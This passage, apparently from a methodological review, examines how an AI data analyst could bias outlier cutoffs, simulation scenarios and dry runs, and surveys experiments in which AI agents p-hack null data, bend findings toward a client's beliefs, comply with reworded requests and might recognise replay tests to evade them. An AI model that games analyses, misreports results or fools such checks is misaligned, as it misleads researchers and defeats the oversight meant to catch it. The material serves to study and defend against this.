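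Karch also simulated groups that truly differed. In one log-normal setting, a common cutoff shrank the estimated difference by 16% at every sample size from 50 to 10,000. Larger samples give narrower confidence intervals, so the share of intervals that contained the true value fell from 86% to zero. A larger real dataset would likewise make an estimate based on a biased cutoff look more precise without reducing the bias.

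A separate cutoff for each group is sometimes better than a common one. *The Appropriateness of Outlier Exclusion Approaches Depends on the Expected Contamination*, a commentary on André's paper, points to cases where a common cutoff would make selection bias worse. It concludes that the right rule depends on assumptions about how the data arise. In a dry run, whoever builds the generator makes those assumptions.

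Studies of response times (how quickly people react in an experiment) address a different problem, p-hacking with exclusion rules. Morís Fernández and Vadillo (2020), in *Flexibility in reaction time analysis*, ran a million simulations on each of 14 datasets, two of them real, with no true difference between conditions. A single fixed method gave 5% false positives. Choosing among cutoffs of 2, 2.5 and 3 standard deviations raised this to 8–9%, and choosing among 24 combinations of cutoffs, transformations and averages raised it to 16–17%. Vankov (2023), in *The hazards of dealing with response time outliers*, found that choosing among three methods doubled the false positive rate and choosing among six tripled it.

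Freezing the code prevents this kind of search, but it does not prevent the bias Karch found, because that bias comes from a single rule that the analyst could have frozen in advance.

### Why intent is hard to prove

Honest researchers use very different cutoffs. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) looked at roughly 30 articles and found that "too slow" could mean slower than 1,000, 1,200, 1,500, 2,000, 3,000 or 5,000 milliseconds, among other definitions. They pointed out that none of these is necessarily wrong, so any of them is easy to justify. Vankov examined 35 papers on the Stroop effect in one journal and found 25 different methods. None of the papers justified its choice. In medical cost studies, according to Weichle and colleagues, researchers often trim anywhere from the top 0.5% to the top 20% of costs.

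Cutoffs also have legitimate uses. In Vankov's simulations, contaminating 20% of the response times with random noise cut the chance of detecting a real effect from more than 80% to 40%. A referee who distrusted every cutoff would reject a lot of sensible work.

The $81,300 cutoff also has an innocent explanation. If an earlier paper gave A's real mean cost as $16,487 and the standard deviation as $21,612, the mean plus three standard deviations would be $81,323. An honest analyst could use that familiar rule, round the result and arrive at the same cutoff as a dishonest one.

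The combination of cutoff and generator looks odd. Simulated costs on A have a standard deviation of only about $6,000, so the cutoff is more than 11 standard deviations above their mean. An analyst who had used the earlier paper to set the cutoff should have used it to set the generator too. The mismatch could still be careless rather than deliberate, but a referee can reject the cutoff without deciding which.

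### Asking for a written reason

A written reason is useful if someone can check it against the records. *Telemedical monitoring of patients with chronic heart failure has a positive effect* excluded patients who cost more than €100,000 in a year, following a health insurer's rule. The insurer assumes costs this high come from events unrelated to the disease, such as accidents. A custodian could look at the excluded patients' files and count how many had accidents. If most were in intensive care with heart failure, the reason would be wrong.

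A reason that only cites common practice is much weaker. *Sequential reaching in older adults*, a study of arm movements, defends its cutoff of 2.5 standard deviations by citing simulation studies and says the researchers chose it in advance. But it applies the cutoff separately within each condition, which André warned against. An AI analyst can easily write an equally well-referenced defense of almost any cutoff.

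Even so, requiring a reason for a threshold makes the analyst commit to a claim that a referee can check. If the analyst writes "three standard deviations above the published mean", the referee can calculate the same quantity in the generator and find the mismatch.

### Reporting a range of thresholds

Simmons and colleagues would require researchers who exclude observations to report the result with those observations included. *Approximating vaccine delivery costs to reach zero-dose children* did this and estimated the average cost per dose as $8.65 with outliers and $6.12 without them. A threshold sensitivity curve extends the idea by showing the result at many cutoffs. For the hospital study, it would look like this:

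| Cutoff | Difference in simulated data (log-SD 0.5) | Difference in real data (log-SD 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2,509 | $3,650 |
| $200,000 | $2,509 | $3,327 |
| $150,000 | $2,509 | $3,110 |
| $100,000 | $2,508 | $2,673 |
| $81,300 | $2,504 | $2,401 |
| $60,000 | $2,478 | $1,972 |

The simulated curve is almost flat, so an analyst could present it as proof that the cutoff doesn't matter. The problem is visible only in the curve from the real data, so the final run has to calculate that curve. This still follows the rule of running the code once, as long as the list of cutoffs is part of the frozen code and the custodian releases all the results together.

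Someone other than the analyst should choose the list of cutoffs, because an analyst could propose cutoffs from $78,000 to $85,000, over which even the real result barely changes. The list should always include the result with no cutoff.

A steep curve doesn't show which cutoff is right. If a typing error had given one of B's patients a $3 million bill, that bill would add about $600 to B's mean, and the result with no cutoff would be misleading. The curve's shape helps distinguish an error from real data, because a single error produces a sudden jump at one value, while a long tail of real patients produces a gradual slope like the one in the table.

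Simmons and colleagues warn that their requirements won't help against wilful deception, because they rely on researchers to report honestly. If a custodian runs the code, the analyst can't leave out an inconvenient row.

### Counting exclusions before anyone sees the outcomes

Before releasing any averages, the custodian can run the criteria on the real table and count the patients they remove. The dry runs predict 0.44 exclusions, but the real count would be about 235. If the generator's assumptions were correct, five or more exclusions would happen only about once in 10,000 studies, so a limit of five would almost never stop an honest study.

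In this study the count carries some information about the outcome, because the cutoff applies to cost, which is the outcome. A count of 235 shows that the real costs have a long tail, so the analyst shouldn't be allowed to choose a new cutoff after seeing the count. It is safer to decide beforehand that the main analysis will keep everyone if the count exceeds the limit.

The total number of exclusions can also look right when they are split unevenly between treatments. In the first hospital example, a $200,000 cutoff removed only 25 patients, but all of them were on A, which reversed the result. If the generator had predicted 25 exclusions split evenly between the treatments, checking the total would not have revealed the problem. *Designing, conducting, and reporting reproducible animal experiments* warns that unequal exclusions can bias a comparison, and recommends deciding on exclusions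 without knowing which group each animal is in. Here, a referee with no say over the cutoff could see the count for each treatment, with both counts hidden from the analyst.

### Letting someone else calibrate the generator

The custodian could also estimate the spread of costs from the real table, without using the treatment labels, and build the generator from that estimate. If the log-SD is 1 in both groups and their log-means differ by 0.2, the log-SD of all the costs together is 1.005. A dry run with that value would show, before anyone compared the real treatments, that the cutoff shrinks the difference by about a third.

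The analyst should submit its cutoff before the custodian reveals anything about the real costs. If the custodian publishes the spread first, the analyst can use the formulas above to find the cutoff that shrinks the gap by any chosen amount. An analyst may still have the costs from earlier papers or from its training, but the calibrated dry run would expose its cutoff too.

Calibrating the spread still leaves a choice between a gamma and a log-normal distribution. The custodian can avoid that choice by randomly drawing real costs for two simulated groups and multiplying one group's costs by a known factor, such as 1.22. The simulated costs then have a realistic tail, and the custodian still knows the true difference. But the two distributions differ only by that factor, so this generator would not reproduce some of the bias that arises when one treatment's costs are inherently more variable,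 as in Karch's simulations. The custodian would have to simulate that case separately.

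## Simulation studies: choosing which scenarios to test

A dry run can mislead even if the generator is realistic and every reported number is accurate, because the analyst can leave out the scenarios where the criteria do badly.

For the $200,000 cutoff in the first hospital example, the generator might have two settings. One sets how many patients cost $300,000, which can be none, 25 on each treatment, or 25 on A only. The other sets the average cost of B's remaining patients at $12,000, $12,500, $13,000 or $13,500, while A's remaining patients always average $12,000. Together, the settings give 12 scenarios, all plausible.

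The cutoff is harmless in eight of the 12 scenarios. If no patient costs $300,000, it removes nobody. If each treatment has 25 such patients, it lowers both means by about $1,440 and changes the gap between them by less than $10. In the other four scenarios, only A has these patients, so the cutoff lowers A's mean by $1,440 and does not change B's. An analyst who wants A to look cheap can report only five of the harmless scenarios, with thousands of simulated tables for each, and truthfully state that the cutoff always changed the gap by less than $10.

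As with the $81,300 cutoff, none of the three checks reveals this, because the code follows its specification. Someone has to read the list of scenarios and notice what is missing.

### The odds of missing a failure

An analyst who chooses which 5 of the 12 scenarios to test can miss all four failures every time. If someone else picks the five at random, the chance of missing all four is about 7%, because 56 of the 792 possible draws contain only harmless scenarios.

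Random draws are less reliable when failures are rarer:

| Scenarios drawn | Chance of missing 4 failures in 12 | Chance of missing 2 in 12 | Chance of missing 1 in 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 55% | 75% |
| 5 | 7% | 32% | 58% |
| 8 | 0.2% | 9% | 33% |
| 12 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Dry runs take little compute, so running all 12 usually makes sense. A referee who understands the generator can also run fewer and still do better than chance by including at least one scenario from each of the three arrangements of expensive patients.

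The analyst can still manipulate the list of scenarios. If it adds 28 harmless ones, a random draw of five from the resulting 40 misses every failure 57% of the time. The average distortion also falls from $480 to $144, so a report should give the worst scenario as well as the average.

An analyst that draws in private can also redraw until it gets five harmless scenarios, which takes about 14 attempts on average. Basing the draw on a lottery number published after the analyst has registered the list would prevent this.

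### How to make a useless method look good

Statisticians face the same temptation when they test their own methods on simulated data. *Living Synthetic Benchmarks* (Bartoš, Pawel and Siepe, 2026) opens with Bradley Efron's 2001 remark that it is "easy to inadvertently cheat by choosing favorable examples".

Pawel, Kook and Reeve (2023), in *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies*, list 20 questionable practices in studies that use simulations to compare methods:

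| Stage | Questionable practices |
|---|---|
| Design | Leaving any of these vague: the aim, the process that generates the data, the methods to compare, the quantities to estimate, the evaluation criteria, the handling of missing values. Not justifying the number of simulations. |
| Execution | Changing any of these to get the desired result: the aim, the data-generating process, the competing methods, the tuning of each method, the evaluation criteria, the rules for including or excluding runs, the number of simulations, the random seed. |
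| Reporting | Inventing reasons for choices afterwards. Reporting only favorable results. Omitting the uncertainty that comes from running a limited number of simulations. Not sharing what others need to rerun the code. Not describing the study well enough for others to repeat it. |

One of these practices involves choosing which simulated datasets to include in the results. When a method fails to produce an answer on some datasets, a researcher can try different ways of handling the failures until the favored method comes out ahead. An AI analyst could do the same with dry runs. If its code crashes on 3% of simulated tables, and those tables contain the most expensive patients, leaving them out makes the criteria look better than they are.

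Pawel and colleagues invented a method called AINET to show how much damage these practices can do. It predicts yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a patient has a disease. AINET modifies the elastic net, a kind of regression that shrinks the weight on each variable to avoid fitting noise. It first uses another algorithm, a random forest, to estimate which variables matter, and then shrinks their weights less. They had no reason to expect AINET to predict better than the ordinary elastic net, though its design sounds sensible.

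A preregistered simulation study compared AINET with four established methods in 128 scenarios that varied the sample size (from 100 to 5,000), the number of cases per variable, the correlation between variables, and how common the outcome was. The main measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened. AINET performed almost identically to the elastic net and no better than plain logistic regression.

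Then they set out to reverse that conclusion. They changed the generator so that only a few variables mattered and one had a nonlinear effect. AINET now beat logistic regression when there were few cases per variable. It still barely improved on the elastic net, so they dropped the elastic net from the comparison. AINET was still no better than the remaining competitors in some scenarios, so they reported only the scenarios with few cases per variable.

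The researchers could excuse each step. They could say that the three remaining competitors already ranged from simple to flexible, that journals want short papers, and that AINET was designed for data with many variables and few patients.

A peer reviewer might notice that the elastic net is missing and ask for it. But Pawel and colleagues point out that some practices, such as switching from one evaluation criterion to another, are impossible to spot without a preregistered protocol. The same must be true of dropping scenarios after trying them, because the paper shows only the scenarios that remain.

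AINET is the right test for an adversarial analyst because it shows what people can do when they try to mislead. It doesn't measure how often researchers try to mislead.

### Choices by researchers and by AI systems

In *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods* (2022), Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues took pairs of methods built for the same task and tested each method on the data and competitors that the other's inventors had chosen. One pair was designed to find genes whose activity differs between groups. The first method ranked first in 13 of the 15 settings its inventors had simulated, but ranked last in 17 of the 24 settings the other team had simulated. The second method ranked last in 10 of the first team's 15 settings.

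Three of the four methods that Nießl and colleagues examined did worse on the other team's design, mostly because the datasets differed. *Statistical parametric simulation studies based on real data* (2025) likewise describes the data-generating process as an especially influential choice. The method that held up, NEMO, was the one whose inventors had tested it on a design from an earlier comparison study. Four methods are too few to generalize from, and Nießl and colleagues don't assume that anyone cheated. Researchers know their own method best and tend to test it on the kind of data they built it for.

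AI systems can also favor easy tests without being told to. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, asked two AI research systems to choose 4 of 20 datasets for evaluating a new method. The datasets had meaningless names, and the researchers had secretly sorted them into five levels of difficulty. When one system, The AI Scientist v2, could see the best previous score on each dataset, 47.1% of its choices came from the easiest level. Without the scores, 18.0% did, close to the 20% expected by chance.

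Difficulty had little effect on the choices of the other system, Agent Laboratory. In 82.4% of the runs in which it made a choice, it took the first four datasets on the list, regardless of how the list was ordered. This would let whoever writes the list decide which scenarios the system tests, even though the system isn't cheating. Both systems date from 2025 and used older models, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

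### A system that plans its own failure scenarios

*Automated Synthesis and Adversarial Validation of Executable Causal Research Pipelines* (Girshovitz, Zeltzer and Gilad-Bachrach, 2026) introduces ARA, an AI system that tries to make its own tests hard. It takes a research question and a data dictionary and writes a script to estimate a treatment's effect.

One agent proposes a study protocol, and a second agent criticizes it for at least two rounds. A planning agent then chooses up to three ways the study's assumptions could fail. For example, a study that compares how two groups change over time may assume that both would have changed equally without the treatment. A failure scenario could make the groups change by different amounts even without it.

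ARA simulates a baseline dataset in which the assumptions hold, plus one dataset for each failure. The script has to recover the known effect and detect the planted problems. The agent that writes the script can't see the true answers. If the script fails, another agent repairs it and the tests start again, for up to 12 rounds. ARA then returns the last script, which runs on the real data even if it never passed.

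Girshovitz and colleagues tested ARA on 33 published studies with known estimates, asking each question in an explicit and a vague form. For comparison, they had Claude Opus 4.6 write a single script for each question with no protocol or testing.

| Result on 33 cases | ARA, explicit | Single script, explicit | ARA, vague | Single script, vague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No confidence interval | 11 | 7 | 13 | 5 |
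| Script failed outright | 9 | 7 | 11 | 5 |
| Average cost per run | $12.83 | $0.15 | $11.94 | $0.14 |

ARA never produced a confidence interval on the opposite side of zero from the published one, whereas the single scripts did so once. ARA's estimates were closer to the published ones than the scripts' were on explicit questions (average scaled error of 30%, against 39%) but further away on vague ones. Some of its missing intervals were deliberate omissions, because ARA had found that the data lacked something the design needed.

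A single wrong sign in 33 cases is weak evidence that ARA is safer. The results also combine scripts that passed the simulated tests with scripts that ran out of rounds, and Girshovitz and colleagues say future work should separate them. Anyone using such a system to freeze inclusion criteria would need a stricter rule that never lets an unapproved script run on the real data.

ARA's simulated data have the same column names and types as the real table but aren't meant to match its variance. A cost cutoff could therefore pass every test and still remove many real patients, as the $81,300 cutoff did.

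ARA also uses the same AI model to plan the failure scenarios and write the code. Hiding the true answers from the script writer prevents it from copying them, but the model may overlook the same problem in both roles. An adversarial model could plan only failures that its code already handles. If three scenarios were chosen from the list of 12, a random draw would miss all four failures a quarter of the time, and an adversarial planner would always miss them.

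### Registering the scenarios in advance

Pawel and colleagues recommend that researchers preregister a protocol for their simulations. For a dry run, the protocol would list the scenarios, the number of simulated tables, the random seeds, the amount of distortion that counts as a failure, and what happens if the code crashes. Wei and colleagues' system similarly fixes its thresholds for reporting a finding before it computes any statistic.

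A protocol prevents the analyst from dropping an inconvenient scenario later, but Pawel and colleagues admit that a researcher can experiment until the results look right and only then write the protocol. This is harder to prevent with simulated data than with real data, because a custodian can lock up the hospital's records but anyone can simulate new ones. An AI analyst could try thousands of scenarios before registering any, or use formulas like those for the $81,300 cutoff to find the inconvenient ones without running a simulation.

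Requiring the analyst to work on a machine that records everything would help. Luo and colleagues tested whether a language model could detect flaws such as selective choice of datasets in AI-generated research. The model was right 51% of the time when given only the final paper, about as good as guessing, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code. A log can show which scenarios the analyst tried and abandoned, but not which ones it ruled out in advance because it predicted poor results.

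### Letting someone else choose

A stronger remedy is to have another party choose the scenarios and keep them secret until the code is frozen. *Automated versus do-it-yourself methods for causal inference* (Dorie, Hill and colleagues, 2017) describes a competition that worked much like this. The organizers took patient characteristics from a real study of pregnancies and simulated the treatments and outcomes. In one version, teams submitted a program without seeing the data, and the organizers ran it on 7,700 datasets. They allowed no resubmissions and had no public leaderboard, since either can lead people to fit their methods to the test.

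Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, later ran 20 scripts written by ChatGPT Codex 5.2, now an older model, on the same 7,700 datasets. Three scripts crashed, and five had extreme errors, exceeding 100 billion standard deviations in two cases. Some causes were subtle, such as weighting the sample incorrectly. Eight other scripts did about as well as the middle-ranking human entries.

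If scenarios are too similar, participants may be able to guess the answers. For the conference's 2026 challenge, Perrett, Deshpande and Hill (2026), in *More Treatments More Problems*, created 9,000 datasets in 18 settings without knowing which methods the participants would use. They worried that participants who saw all the datasets could find patterns across them. If one treatment always beat another by 4 points, for example, participants could report that difference without analyzing the data. So they drew the effect sizes and the shapes of the relationships at random, and scrambled the treatment labels.

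For the hospital study, the analyst could use a public set of scenarios to find bugs, while the custodian keeps a second set hidden for a single test after the freeze. If the analyst can revise its criteria and try again, each result reveals something about the hidden set. Even if the custodian answers only "pass" or "fail", ten attempts can distinguish up to 1,024 possible sets.

An outside referee can also choose scenarios badly. *Beyond Publication-Bias Detection* (2026) warns against judging methods on unusual cases in which they all fail, and a referee who tests only absurd scenarios would reject good criteria. A referee may also overlook the scenario that matters. In *Atlantic Causal Inference Conference (ACIC) Data Analysis Challenge 2017*, Hahn, Dorie and Murray (2019) say that results are more credible when the people who generate the data are separate from those who submit methods,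 but that any simulation study is still limited.

Scenarios also stop being secret over time. Dorie and colleagues published their simulation code for anyone to use, so later AI models may have trained on it. A custodian would need to write new scenarios for each study, or at least draw new values for the old ones.

Athey, Imbens and colleagues (2019), in *Using Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks for the Design of Monte Carlo Simulations*, propose limiting researchers' freedom to choose scenarios by training a neural network on a real dataset and using it to generate similar ones. Someone still has to choose the real dataset, and the method tests the criteria mainly in conditions like those in that dataset. If it comes from a hospital with few expensive patients, the simulated datasets will also have few.

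### Shared benchmarks

Bartoš and colleagues propose permanently separating the design of methods from the design of their tests, using "living synthetic benchmarks". These are public collections of simulated datasets, methods and performance measures. Someone who invents a method tests it on all the existing scenarios, and someone who thinks of a new scenario adds it and runs the existing methods on it.

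Their prototype covers methods that correct for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish striking results more often than dull ones. It combines four sets of scenarios from earlier studies. One of the newer methods, p-uniform*, performed about as well as similar methods on two of the sets but was erratic on the other two, apparently because some simulated literatures contained few or no statistically nonsignificant results. A paper that used only the first two sets could have recommended p-uniform* while reporting all its results accurately.

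A shared benchmark still covers only the scenarios that people have contributed. Contributors can shift the average ranking by adding many similar scenarios, like the 28 harmless ones in the hospital example. The maintainers may also have a stake in the results. Bartoš discloses being an author of one of the methods in the prototype, although other researchers designed all of its scenarios.

Bartoš and colleagues designed the benchmarks for methods that many studies reuse. One such method is the rule "drop everything more than three standard deviations from the mean", and a benchmark could show when it distorts a comparison. A $200,000 cutoff for one hospital's patients would need scenarios based on that hospital. Because the scenarios are public, an adversarial analyst can also check its criteria against all of them in advance and look for a rule that fails only in a situation nobody has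 added yet.

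## Experiments on AI analysts: how they use the freedom they have

All three loopholes depend on the analyst preferring one answer and acting on that preference. Several experiments have tested whether AI agents do this. In nearly all of them, the agent could look at the data before choosing an analysis, which a freeze is supposed to prevent. The experiments therefore measure how willing agents are to exploit a choice, and reveal less about how well an agent could exploit one without seeing the data.

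### A request for one compelling finding

In *Inference after coding agents*, Florian Gunsilius, David Van Dijcke and Kaspar Wüthrich simulated 100 trials of an imaginary program meant to help people find work. Each trial had 2,000 participants, half of them in the program, and recorded nine outcomes, such as employment and earnings, after 6 and 12 months. The program had no effect on any outcome. The researchers gave the data to four AI agents and told them the team needed "one compelling, defensible finding" for its next study. A codebook fixed the type of regression, but the agents could choose the outcome, the follow-up date and the inclusion rule that determined which participants they analyzed.

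An analyst who chose one test in advance would find a significant effect in about 5 of the 100 trials. The agents reported one between 54% and 98% of the time:

| Agent | Usable reports | Reports with a significant lead finding | Tests the agent counted in those reports (median) | Share of those reports that open with no concrete reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 99 | 97 | 90 | 85% |
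| GPT-6.1-Sol | 100 | 88 | 312 | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100 | 74 | 342 | 31% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97 | 52 | 378 | 35% |

Testing every outcome at both dates takes 18 tests. If they were independent, at least one would be significant by chance in 60% of trials. Reaching GPT-6-Luna's 98% would take about 76 independent tests, so it must have searched further, for example among subgroups. But the agents that searched the most did not report the largest number of significant findings. Claude Opus 5.5 counted more tests than any other agent and led with a significant result least often.

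The Claude models were also more open about the weakness of their findings. Sonnet stated in the opening of 65% of its significant reports that the finding failed, for instance because it did not survive a correction for the number of tests, and Opus did so in 54%. A careful reader would not be misled by those reports, but someone who used a program to collect only the main p-values would be, because the agents never reported the corrected value as the main one.

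An agent's own correction for multiple testing is unreliable because it depends on how many tests the agent happens to run. On another dataset, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 analyses and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. On random subsets of the same data, its count ranged from 6 to 194.

Simulated data might have encouraged unusual behavior, so the researchers repeated the test with GPT-6-Luna on data from three published economics studies. They shuffled the treatment labels in two and invented a treatment in the third, so there was again no real effect to find. The lead finding was significant in 97% of 102 datasets.

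Freezing the code works well against this kind of search. GPT-6-Luna also had to save a program that reran only its chosen analysis. Gunsilius and colleagues took programs it had written for trials with a real effect and ran them on thousands of new trials with no effect. The programs gave significant results 4.1% to 5.9% of the time, about the rate expected from a valid test.

Freezing the program stops an AI analyst from exploiting chance patterns, because they don't recur in new data, but the analyst can still write criteria that exploit a real feature it expects in the records, such as the 25 very expensive patients on treatment A.

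### The replay test

When nobody has frozen the analysis, Gunsilius and colleagues correct the p-value afterward. They use the fact that a researcher can reset an AI agent and make it do the same job again, which is impossible with a human analyst. Their replay test has three steps:

1. The agent analyzes the full dataset, reports a p-value and saves its analysis as a program.
2. The researcher draws random subsets of the data and runs the saved program on each. A subset is favorable if its p-value is no larger than the original one.
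3. Fresh copies of the agent, with the original instructions, analyze subsets of both kinds. The researcher records how often they choose the original analysis again.

The selection multiplier, λ, is the rate at which the agent chooses the analysis on favorable data, divided by the rate at which it chooses that analysis overall. The corrected p-value is the original multiplied by λ. At λ = 2.42, a p-value of 0.02 becomes 0.048.

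Suppose there is no effect. An analysis chosen in advance then gives a p-value of 0.02 or less in 2% of datasets. If the agent is 2.42 times as likely to choose that analysis on those datasets as it is overall, 4.8% of the reports that use it will have a p-value that small (2.42 × 2%).

If a₁ is the share of favorable subsets on which the agent repeats its choice, a₀ is the share for the other subsets, and p is the original p-value, then:

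λ = a₁ / (p × a₁ + (1 − p) × a₀)

The 2.42 comes from a test with survey data from 154,921 people in 46 countries. GPT-6-Luna was told about a team that works with groups favoring more open immigration, and was asked for the most compelling finding on whether immigration weakens support for the welfare state. It tried six outcomes and chose support for helping the unemployed because that had the clearest negative estimate (p = 0.0123). On the subsets, fresh copies made the same choice in 79 of 500 favorable cases and 32 of 500 others. So a₁ is 0.158, a₀ is 0.064, and λ is 2.42. The corrected p-value is about 0.030, which is still significant.

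The client's side of the debate would have preferred a positive estimate to this finding. The agent favored significant results, whichever side they helped. When the researchers reran it on the full data, it led with the same analysis in 13 of 20 runs for this client and 11 of 20 for a client who wanted less immigration.

In the simulated trials, the correction, using 640 replays per dataset, cut GPT-6-Luna's false positive rate from 98% to 5.1%. But it also made real effects harder to detect. When the program raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, the replay test detected an effect in 49.5% of trials, while a test of employment chosen in advance did so in 78.8%. Where a freeze is possible, it takes less computation and wastes less of the data.

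### An agent that recognizes a replay

The replay test assumes that the agent favors significant results at least as strongly in the replays as it did in the original run. An agent that recognized a replay could break this assumption by ignoring significance during the replays. It would then choose the original analysis equally often on favorable and unfavorable subsets, so the multiplier would be 1 and the p-value would not change. This is the same trick as a data-detecting branch, except that the agent, rather than the code, recognizes the test.

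The test also assumes that the agent implements its analysis correctly and describes it honestly. After each replay, the agent sees a description of the original analysis and judges whether its own is the same. An agent that knew the purpose of the question could deny matches on favorable subsets, which would lower the multiplier. Gunsilius and colleagues call this assumption "trust your agent". They suggest having a stronger model check the matches, and did so in one application. This check helps with false answers about a match, but not with an agent that changes which analysis it chooses.

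The researchers tried to leave no clues that would reveal the test. Each replay agent worked in its own folder and couldn't see the others. In early experiments, agents noticed that the sample size in the codebook didn't match the subset and spent time trying to explain why. The researchers then changed the codebook for every replay. They also drew subsets without repeating any record, since duplicates would be another clue. The early experiments show that agents notice the kind of detail that would let them evade the test, though nothing suggests that they were trying to.

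### Data the model already knows

The clearest case of an agent that didn't select results comes from an experiment with 1990s data on the minimum wage. The economists David Card and Alan Krueger had surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants to see whether a higher minimum wage in New Jersey had reduced employment. Gunsilius and colleagues gave agents the data and asked for the most statistically compelling finding they could justify. Three GPT models had multipliers between 1.72 and 1.98. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a multiplier of 1.00 and declined to lead with the most compelling result in 97.1% of its replays.

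Sonnet also named Card and Krueger in 18.7% of its replays, while GPT-6.1-Sol never did. Sonnet may have recognized the study and recalled which analysis was standard, but that probably wasn't the main reason it declined. When the researchers disguised the data by changing variable names, scales, years and place names, Sonnet still declined in 97.9% of replays, and its multiplier was 1.01.

Sonnet still named the economists in 10.6% of replays, so the disguise only partly worked. Even 18.7% is a minimum for how often it recognized the data, since a model can recognize a study without mentioning it.

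A freeze is less effective when the model recognizes the data, because its training already included the results that the freeze is meant to hide. The model could use those results to propose the $200,000 cutoff, which would remove only patients on A.

Models sometimes rely on such memories. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) used a well-known dataset on whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. In pilot runs, some agents recalled published findings instead of analyzing the data.

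How much memorized information a model needs depends on the loophole. The main result, that A costs more than B, doesn't show which cutoff would reverse it. That requires some information about the most expensive patients on each treatment, and a published histogram might be enough.

Other evidence suggests that recognition is less of a problem for obscure data. For the three economics studies with altered treatments, the researchers removed names and changed dates, then searched the logs of 24,542 sessions and found no mention of the original authors or titles. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tested two agents on 54 papers, some published after the agents' training data ended. The better agent, Claude Code, averaged 93.4% accuracy and outperformed the other on both the older and the newer papers, so its lead didn't depend only on papers it might have seen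 in training. However, an adversarial analyst that did remember a study would use that memory.

A custodian can reduce the risk by using records that are unpublished or newer than the model's training data. Asking the model to guess how many patients cost more than $200,000 might reveal what it learned in training, but an adversarial model could deliberately guess badly.

### Refusals and reworded requests

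Agents often refuse when a request sounds dishonest. In *Do Claude Code and Codex p-Hack?*, Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) ran 640 sessions with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Codex, using four published papers that had found no clear effect. When the researchers openly asked for a significant result, both agents refused and called it misconduct. When the researchers instead presented a search for larger estimates as a way of reporting uncertainty, the agents complied and the estimates grew.

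Ordinary requests gave much better results. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) note in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* that, in this kind of experiment, wording that was neutral or only hinted at a direction produced modest shifts.

These refusals offer little protection against biased inclusion criteria, because a request for criteria, such as "Suggest a cutoff that removes implausible bills," rarely sounds like misconduct. An exclusion can also easily pass as advice. In the company A/B tests mentioned earlier, an AI agent recommended removing the readings from unfavorable days. That report comes from actual use and concerns which records to keep, so it is closer to the hospital study than most of the experiments are, but one recommendation doesn't show how often agents do this.

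### Beliefs

A client may make its opinion clear without asking for anything improper. Miao and colleagues tested the effect of opinions by giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 a short description of its own beliefs, such as that immigration weakens the welfare state, and then telling it to analyze the data rigorously. They used four questions, two opposing beliefs for each question, and 20 agents for each belief, for a total of 160 analyses. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models in ten rounds and chose one to report.

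Agents with opposite beliefs tended to report opposite results. On immigration, the gap between the two sides was 72% as large as the gap among human research teams who had analyzed the same question. A smaller gap remained when the researchers shuffled the data to remove any link between immigration and attitudes to welfare, and also when they specified in advance exactly which quantity to estimate.

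According to the logs, the two sides got nearly identical results in the first round. Their results then diverged because each agent used its earlier results to decide what to try next. One agent took a negative estimate as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. Another blamed a very similar estimate on differences between countries and added controls. The final choice widened the gap.

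When each analysis was judged on its own, an AI reviewer passed 86% of them, and a majority of human experts passed 78% of a sample of 40. Each analysis cost about $1.68 and took 15 minutes, so a client could buy dozens and keep the one it liked best.

However, the effect seems to have disappeared in newer models. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment with the original prompts, after fixing a data file that had assigned some respondents to the wrong country. With Sonnet 4.6, they found the same pattern as before. Among the analyses that passed review, 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents found a significant negative effect, and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents found a significant positive one. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent found a significant effect in the direction of its belief.

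GPT-6-Luna ignored the opinion it was given, but when asked for a compelling result, it reported a significant finding in 97 of 99 trials where there was no effect. Its resistance to the opinion therefore does not make it a trustworthy analyst, and a test that used only one of these pressures would have been misleading.

### Instructions to confirm a hypothesis

Explicit instructions have affected AI analysts' conclusions more than beliefs about the hypothesis have. Bertran and colleagues ran 4,946 analyses with four models from 2025, three datasets and five versions of the instructions, which ranged from describing the hypothesis as implausible to openly encouraging p-hacking. From the first of these to the last, the share of analyses that supported the hypothesis rose by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Merely describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made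 a modest difference.

An AI auditor read the full record of each run and rejected 57% of the runs whose instructions most strongly encouraged p-hacking, compared with 23% of those with neutral instructions. Even among the runs that the auditor approved, the instructions changed the results.

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) used the immigration question again, with 20 runs each of Claude Code (running Opus 4.7) and OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.5). Telling the agents that the researcher was against immigration changed their methods but not their overall estimates or conclusions. Telling the agents to look for findings that supported the hypothesis also left Claude Code's estimates essentially unchanged, but the share of runs in which it declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%.

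The agent did this by leaving out a rule for drawing a conclusion from the estimates, such as counting the hypothesis as supported if at least four of six estimates are negative and significant. Without such a rule, the agent could point to whichever estimates agreed with the hypothesis.

Freezing the inclusion criteria wouldn't prevent this, because the bias enters after the numbers are final. The frozen code for the hospital study should therefore also contain the rule for the verdict, such as "report that A is cheaper only if the whole 95% confidence interval is below zero".

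The same experiment shows that an agent may follow its own written plan only loosely. Claude Code's plans implied about 20 statistical models on average, but it ran about 53, and every run exceeded its plan. Codex averaged 18 models, close to the 19 it had planned, though individual runs ranged from 2 to 58. Human teams also exceeded their plans, by a factor of 1.8. Plans written in prose did not prevent agents from running extra models. Doing so isn't dishonest in itself, but it gives an agent more results to choose from.

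### Coding agents that exploit tests

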